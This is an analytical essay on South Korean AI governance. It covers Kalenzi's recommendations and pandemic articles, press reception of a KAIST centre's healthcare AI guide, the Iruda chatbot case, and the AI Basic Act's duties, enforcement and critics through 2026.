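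Relying on controversies is also a problem because newspapers are more likely to cover an ethics committee that fails to stop a bad product than one that succeeds. Kalenzi's cases show that self-regulation can fail, but not how often it does or whether public regulation would have done better.

His evidence for public rules consists mostly of laws, proposals and budgets, which show what governments decided but not what happened next. For example, his survey of initiatives does not compare fraud losses before and after China's ban on cryptocurrency transactions, or between similar countries with and without a ban, so it cannot show whether the ban protected anyone.

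There is even less evidence for shared rule-making. Kalenzi favours cooperation between the three groups but leaves how it would work to further research. *Society-oriented AI governance* (2026) proposes a "federated" model in which government and the other parties are equals, because central control is slow and industry may capture it. There is no evidence yet that sharing power works better, and it could also make capture easier. Kalenzi notes that Chinese companies were helping to write facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, while consumer groups are always underrepresented in such work.

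### The paper's recommendations

Kalenzi addresses his recommendations to countries in general, and none is specific to Korea:

- Governments should apply existing law first and update it where necessary. They need new, quickly adaptable rules where the old ones do not fit, as with cryptocurrency fraud, self-driving vehicles or the use of AI to influence politics.
- Each country should set up safeguards sector by sector, particularly in healthcare, security, public safety and transport. His model is a US Food and Drug Administration plan to monitor medical AI over a product's whole life.
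- Governments could follow the example of Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose task was to work out how people can benefit from data-driven technology within the limits of a liberal democracy.
- Public bodies and companies should use their power as buyers and licensors to make suppliers build ethical principles into large projects. Police and security agencies should have guidelines for using the technology.

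The first recommendation fits Kalenzi's diagnosis best, because a government short of specialists can extend a law it already enforces, as Korea did with virtual assets. The British example fits less well, since he criticises company ethics committees for having only advisory power and then recommends a body that, by his own account, did not regulate. He says buying power could help in projects such as city-wide facial recognition, but there the buyer is often the authority whose surveillance people fear, and it has little reason to demand limits on itself.

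### Articles during the pandemic

Kalenzi had developed some of these ideas earlier in articles for the World Economic Forum's website. Kalenzi's author page there lists five articles, four on digital policy and one on racism at universities. Kibae Kim's page on the same site lists none. Kalenzi's page on Policy Forum, an Australian public policy website, has a biography but no articles.

The first of the four, Kalenzi's *Telemedicine can be a COVID-19 game-changer. Here's how* (May 2020), urged governments to let patients consult doctors remotely and use AI symptom checkers at home. He asked regulators everywhere to relax data-sharing laws while preserving "the core of personal information protection", and to let doctors claim payment for remote consultations. He did not specify which protections belonged to the core. The article describes Korea as stuck in "regulatory limbo" despite its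 excellent networks, and does not mention the data law amendments passed that January. It also assumes that the AI tools were ready to use without offering evidence of their accuracy, the kind of claim the healthcare guide would teach readers to question a year later.

In July 2020 Kalenzi and Mekuria Haile Teklemariam published *It's time for a great reset of Africa's e-health systems. Here's how*, which puts the share of Africans with an identity document at only 40 per cent. Without one, a clinic cannot easily link a patient's visits, records and insurance. They therefore called for national identity schemes, health IT systems that can exchange data, and privacy frameworks to go with them. They also proposed expanding small-scale insurance that people pay for by phone. The proposals are for African governments, and Korea serves only as a model of how to teach a population to use computers.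 Kalenzi had practical experience of the subject from working on Uganda's plans for electronic government.

In the article most directly about Korea, *The future of online education* (13 November 2020), Kalenzi, Back and Yim asked why remote teaching had disappointed students in a country where 99.5 per cent of households had internet access. In one survey, half the students had considered taking leave the following semester. In another, of engineering departments, only 5 per cent were satisfied. Kalenzi and colleagues recommended a legal basis for distance education, common standards across institutions, and training for teachers and students. The surveys measured satisfaction, not learning, so they make a better case for training than for any particular standard. Kalenzi also had a business interest in the field. His Forum biography names him as co-founder of Tella, a start-up that teaches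 English in Korea and elsewhere in Asia.

By May 2021 the emphasis had moved from easing data rules to enforcing them. In *Digital contact tracing apps help slow COVID-19. Here's how to increase trust*, Back, Kalenzi and Yim (2021) distinguished three approaches to the data that contact-tracing apps collect. Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Israel updated their laws, the United States relied on self-regulation, and European governments tried to fit the apps into existing data protection law. Back and colleagues advised other countries to review their laws quickly, as the Asian governments had done, to punish people who leak data, and to make sure apps use the data only to trace exposure. They also suggested monitoring the apps before and after release, an approach American regulators were testing for health software. This idea appears again in the 2022 paper.

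Their proposal for Korea and Australia was the most specific. Both governments planned to delete contact-tracing data after a set period, and the article recommends that an independent watchdog carry out the deletion. This was reasonable because Korea had just had a controversy over reports that only half of its QR code data had been destroyed. Citizens cannot see whether a government or a company has erased its copy, so a promise to delete means little unless someone else can check. An effective watchdog would need access to the servers, including those of the companies involved, and the power to penalise a body that kept the data, but the article does not settle either point.

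## Reception, and the rules Korea adopted, 2021 to 2026

### Press coverage of the guide

The healthcare guide got a short burst of press coverage when it came out in August 2021, most of it based on the launch material. The fullest Korean account is *Korean Researchers Present World's First AI Medical Research 'Guidelines'*, by the *Asia Economy* reporter Kim Bong-su. The article lists the guide's five checks and the contributing institutions, quotes So Young Kim, and repeats the guide's faulty comparison of skin-cancer software with dermatologists. Its headline makes the guide, a set of questions for the public, sound like rules for medical researchers.

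The "world's first" in that headline means, according to the article, that researchers from Europe and Asia had never before jointly presented AI guidelines specifically for healthcare. Even this narrow claim is doubtful, because the World Health Organization had published guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health in June 2021, and its expert group included members from both continents. Most of the guide's questions were not new either.

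Trade press coverage was also favourable. HealthExec's *10 questions clinicians—and patients—ought to ask about every AI they encounter* called the guide "helpful" and reprinted ten of its questions, but credited KAIST without naming the centre. Ang's *New guide for AI use in healthcare published in South Korea* also reported a call by John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, for "greater transparency" about training data, but he had said this at a different event and was not talking about the guide. None of the three articles quotes an outside reviewer of the guide or names a hospital, regulator or company that had agreed to use it, so they do not show that it was adopted.

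### A history without the centre

*A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) traces Korean AI governance from a draft robot ethics charter of 2007 to early 2024. It covers ministries, universities, civic groups and companies, but does not mention the centre or its guide in its text or references.

One article is not enough evidence that scholars in general ignored the guide. Lim also leads a group that in some ways competes with the centre, the AI Policy Initiative at Seoul National University, and the article does describe that group's work. NAVER, which runs Korea's most popular search engine, wrote its AI principles with the initiative in February 2021, and in December 2022 it published case studies of how it had applied them to its products. No similar record of adoption is known for the centre's guide.

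### From a chatbot scandal to a law

Park and colleagues attribute much of Korea's turn towards regulation to Iruda, or Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company ScatterLab launched it in December 2020, and it attracted hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month. ScatterLab withdrew it after it made sexist remarks and disclosed personal data. In April 2021 Korea's privacy regulator fined the company for training the model on messages it had collected through its other services without proper consent.

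The regulator ruled that the 2020 exemption for research on pseudonymised data did not apply, because ScatterLab had done too little to hide the identities of the people in the messages, and because running a chatbot that repeated their sentences to strangers did not count as research.

The case complicates the guide's argument that public debate neglects reliability, because people complained about what Iruda said as well as about the leaked data. The imbalance was more in the law than in public opinion. The regulator acted on the data because it enforces a privacy law, and Korea had no equivalent law on the quality of a chatbot's answers.

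In May 2021 the government published a strategy for putting its 2020 ethical standards into practice, still on a voluntary basis. It included education for citizens, researchers and students, a checklist for developers and users, and a public forum. Like the guide, the strategy emphasized public education, but it came out three months earlier, so the published guide cannot have inspired it.

Members of the National Assembly proposed very different AI laws. A July 2021 bill would have required developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy. Another, in November, would have imposed binding duties for "high-risk AI" in seven areas, including systems related to human life. A 2022 bill kept the high-risk category but added the principle that new technology should be permitted first and regulated later. A combined bill stalled in 2023 because companies objected to the high-risk rules and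 civic groups to the permit-first principle. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

### What the Act requires of medical AI

The Act promotes the AI industry and places duties on AI businesses. The heaviest duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in areas the law lists. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the list ends with the assessment of schoolchildren and any further area the government adds by decree. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, by the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이, 2026), includes medicine, lending, insurance and hiring among the fields that need close examination. A business must decide before release whether its product is high-impact,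 and can ask the science ministry if it is unsure.

The US International Trade Administration's summary, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, lists what operators of high-impact AI should prepare: risk management plans, ways to explain results, safeguards for users, human oversight and records. A draft ministry notice would make risk management a documented programme covering the product's whole life, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Kalenzi had recommended a similar approach in 2022.

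The table compares the guide's five checks with the duties in Article 34, as the Assembly passed it in 2024.

| The guide's check | Nearest duty in the Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the data is known | Explain the training data in outline, where technically possible | An outline need not identify the source |
| Someone collected or selected the data for its present purpose | None in Article 34 | Only the guide includes this check |
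| Developers have stated limitations and assumptions | Explain the result and the main criteria behind it | The criteria may not reveal what the model assumes about patients |
| Developers have addressed biases | Manage risks | Bias is one risk among many, with no separate test |
| Someone has tested the product in the real world | Manage risks | Article 34 does not require a trial in real use |

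The Act goes further than the guide on supervision. The guide assumes that a doctor makes the final decision, but does not require anyone to oversee the system, keep records or tell patients that a product uses AI. However, the guide covers some products that the Act's stricter duties may not reach, such as lifestyle apps and tools for drug development. Government guidelines exempt AI that serves as a research tool, and drug companies are unsure whether the exemption applies to software that searches for candidate drugs or predicts toxicity.

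No known document connects the two texts, and one would expect similar overlap between any two lists of requirements for trustworthy AI. The EU's AI Act is a more likely model for the Korean law, since Park and colleagues say Korean legislators were studying it closely.

### Tools that patients never see

The Act may not cover some of the systems that patients are least able to question. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that because it provides loans rather than AI, it is not an AI business under the Act and need not tell applicants about the software. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the law to rule it out, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

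A hospital could make the same argument about a model it built to manage its own beds, like the one in the guide's Chicago case. Its patients would then get no notice that the model existed and have no reason to ask about it.

Kang raised another difficulty, similar to the guide's question about decision weight. If software scores an applicant and an employee makes the decision, the company has to work out how much the score influenced the outcome before it can classify the system. A medical tool may therefore still be high-impact even if a doctor makes the final decision.

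### Enforcement since January 2026

In January 2026 the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines under the Act. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the ministry would open investigations during that time only in extremely exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The guide's questions are meant for an earlier stage, before a hospital buys or uses a product and a patient can be harmed.

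IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, published before the Act took effect, argued that the government had neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quoted ministry documents that described the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also called the grace period "multi-year", though the ministry had committed only to at least one year. The EU has also delayed some of its AI rules, postponing those for hiring and credit scoring to December 2027.

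By late October 2026 the ministry had published draft notices on the duties for high-impact AI (in March) and the safety of high-performance AI (in July), but had finalised neither, according to *Busan Ilbo*'s *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). Non-binding guidelines were available in the meantime, but a supplier of medical software that knew it needed a risk management plan could not yet know exactly what the binding rules would require in it.

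Companies had sent the ministry's help desk 461 online queries by September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI, according to 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant impact", and that a binding law or decree should define it. The queries show that companies are confused about the Act, but they don't measure whether AI products have become safer.

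The first amendments to take effect did more to promote AI than to regulate it. According to *Edaily*'s *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), since 21 July 2026 the law has required public bodies to give AI products priority consideration and has provided for support for people who have difficulty using AI.

In November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, tried to slow new AI legislation. Members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. The committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for misuse of AI that actually endangers life or basic rights and that existing law cannot deal with (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Kalenzi had also put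 existing law first among his recommendations in 2022. Many regulators take this position, and 김's report does not mention Kalenzi or the centre.

### The ethics principles of August 2026

Alongside the Act, the government replaced its general statement of AI ethics. The new statement, which it announced on 24 August 2026, has three core values: human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Below these are seven principles, which Lee (2026) lists in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* as human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency.

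Reliability was not one of the ten requirements in the 2020 standards. Its addition fits the guide's main argument, and the new text, like the guide, ties the standard a system should meet to its purpose. But the seven principles omit data management, a separate requirement in 2020, although the guide puts questions about data first. Neither change is evidence that the ministry had read the guide.

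The principles are not binding. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that there are "no sanctions for not following them" and that their effect would depend on rules for particular industries. An industry official said companies had to do what the principles describe anyway. The government promised checklists, as it had in 2020 and 2021. A checklist for hospitals could include much of what is in the guide, but hospitals would not have to follow it.

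### Critics of the Act

ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, objects to the kind of oversight the Act creates. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), it calls for testing whether AI systems achieve the desired outcomes, in place of "box-ticking paperwork". This proposal supports the guide's emphasis on real-world testing and fits the performance-based Rwandan drone rules that So Young Kim had cited in 2020. But a performance standard needs a threshold, and the guide offers none.

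ITIF also wants Korea to drop the size thresholds in its rules for foreign firms. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had at least 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue or a million daily Korean users. ITIF would make oversight depend only on whether a system is high-impact. Large companies that operate across borders were one of the main concerns in Kalenzi's paper, which supports keeping size as a criterion.

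Korea's main business lobby, the Federation of Korean Industries, sent the ministry 19 requests in October 2026. One would change who can see how a company manages risk. Under the current rules, operators of high-impact AI publish their safety measures on a website or in a similar place, while developers need only make an effort to give information to the businesses that use their systems. The federation wants to end general publication and require developers to give the information to those businesses, *Busan Ilbo* reported. A hospital could then insist on answers to many of the guide's questions, but patients and journalists, who are also among the guide's intended readers, would have less information.

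Civic groups wanted stronger rights from the start. In November 2020 the Consumers Union of Korea published eight principles for consumers in the age of AI, including compensation for harm. In May 2021, 120 organisations issued a declaration (available on the Institute for Digital Rights website) demanding laws to protect human rights, safety and democracy. They later opposed permitting first and regulating afterwards. That position supports Kalenzi's case against leaving rules to industry, but it challenges the centre's declared aim of moving national policy towards promotion and the hope expressed in the guide that public questioning will raise standards without a legal duty to answer.

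Chung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said at the November 2026 seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation, or with how developers and operators should share responsibility for an accident. Chung wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct what an AI system did, but warned against adding rules without first assessing their costs and benefits. Korean law has therefore only partly settled the question of accountability that the guide left open.

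### The centre since 2022

The centre's part in these debates is hard to trace after 2022. Its last dated activities on record are those KAIST logged late that year. An undated KAIST page, *Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR)*, describes it in the present tense as a team of professors and researchers working with the World Economic Forum. Another KAIST page lists only one item under the centre's name, its opening in 2019.

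In 2026 the Forum's website had a page for a *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Korea*, but the page did not describe the centre's work or its host. This is probably the centre the Forum founded with Gyeonggi Province in 2024. There are no known publications by the KAIST centre from 2023 to 2026, and no known announcement that it has closed.
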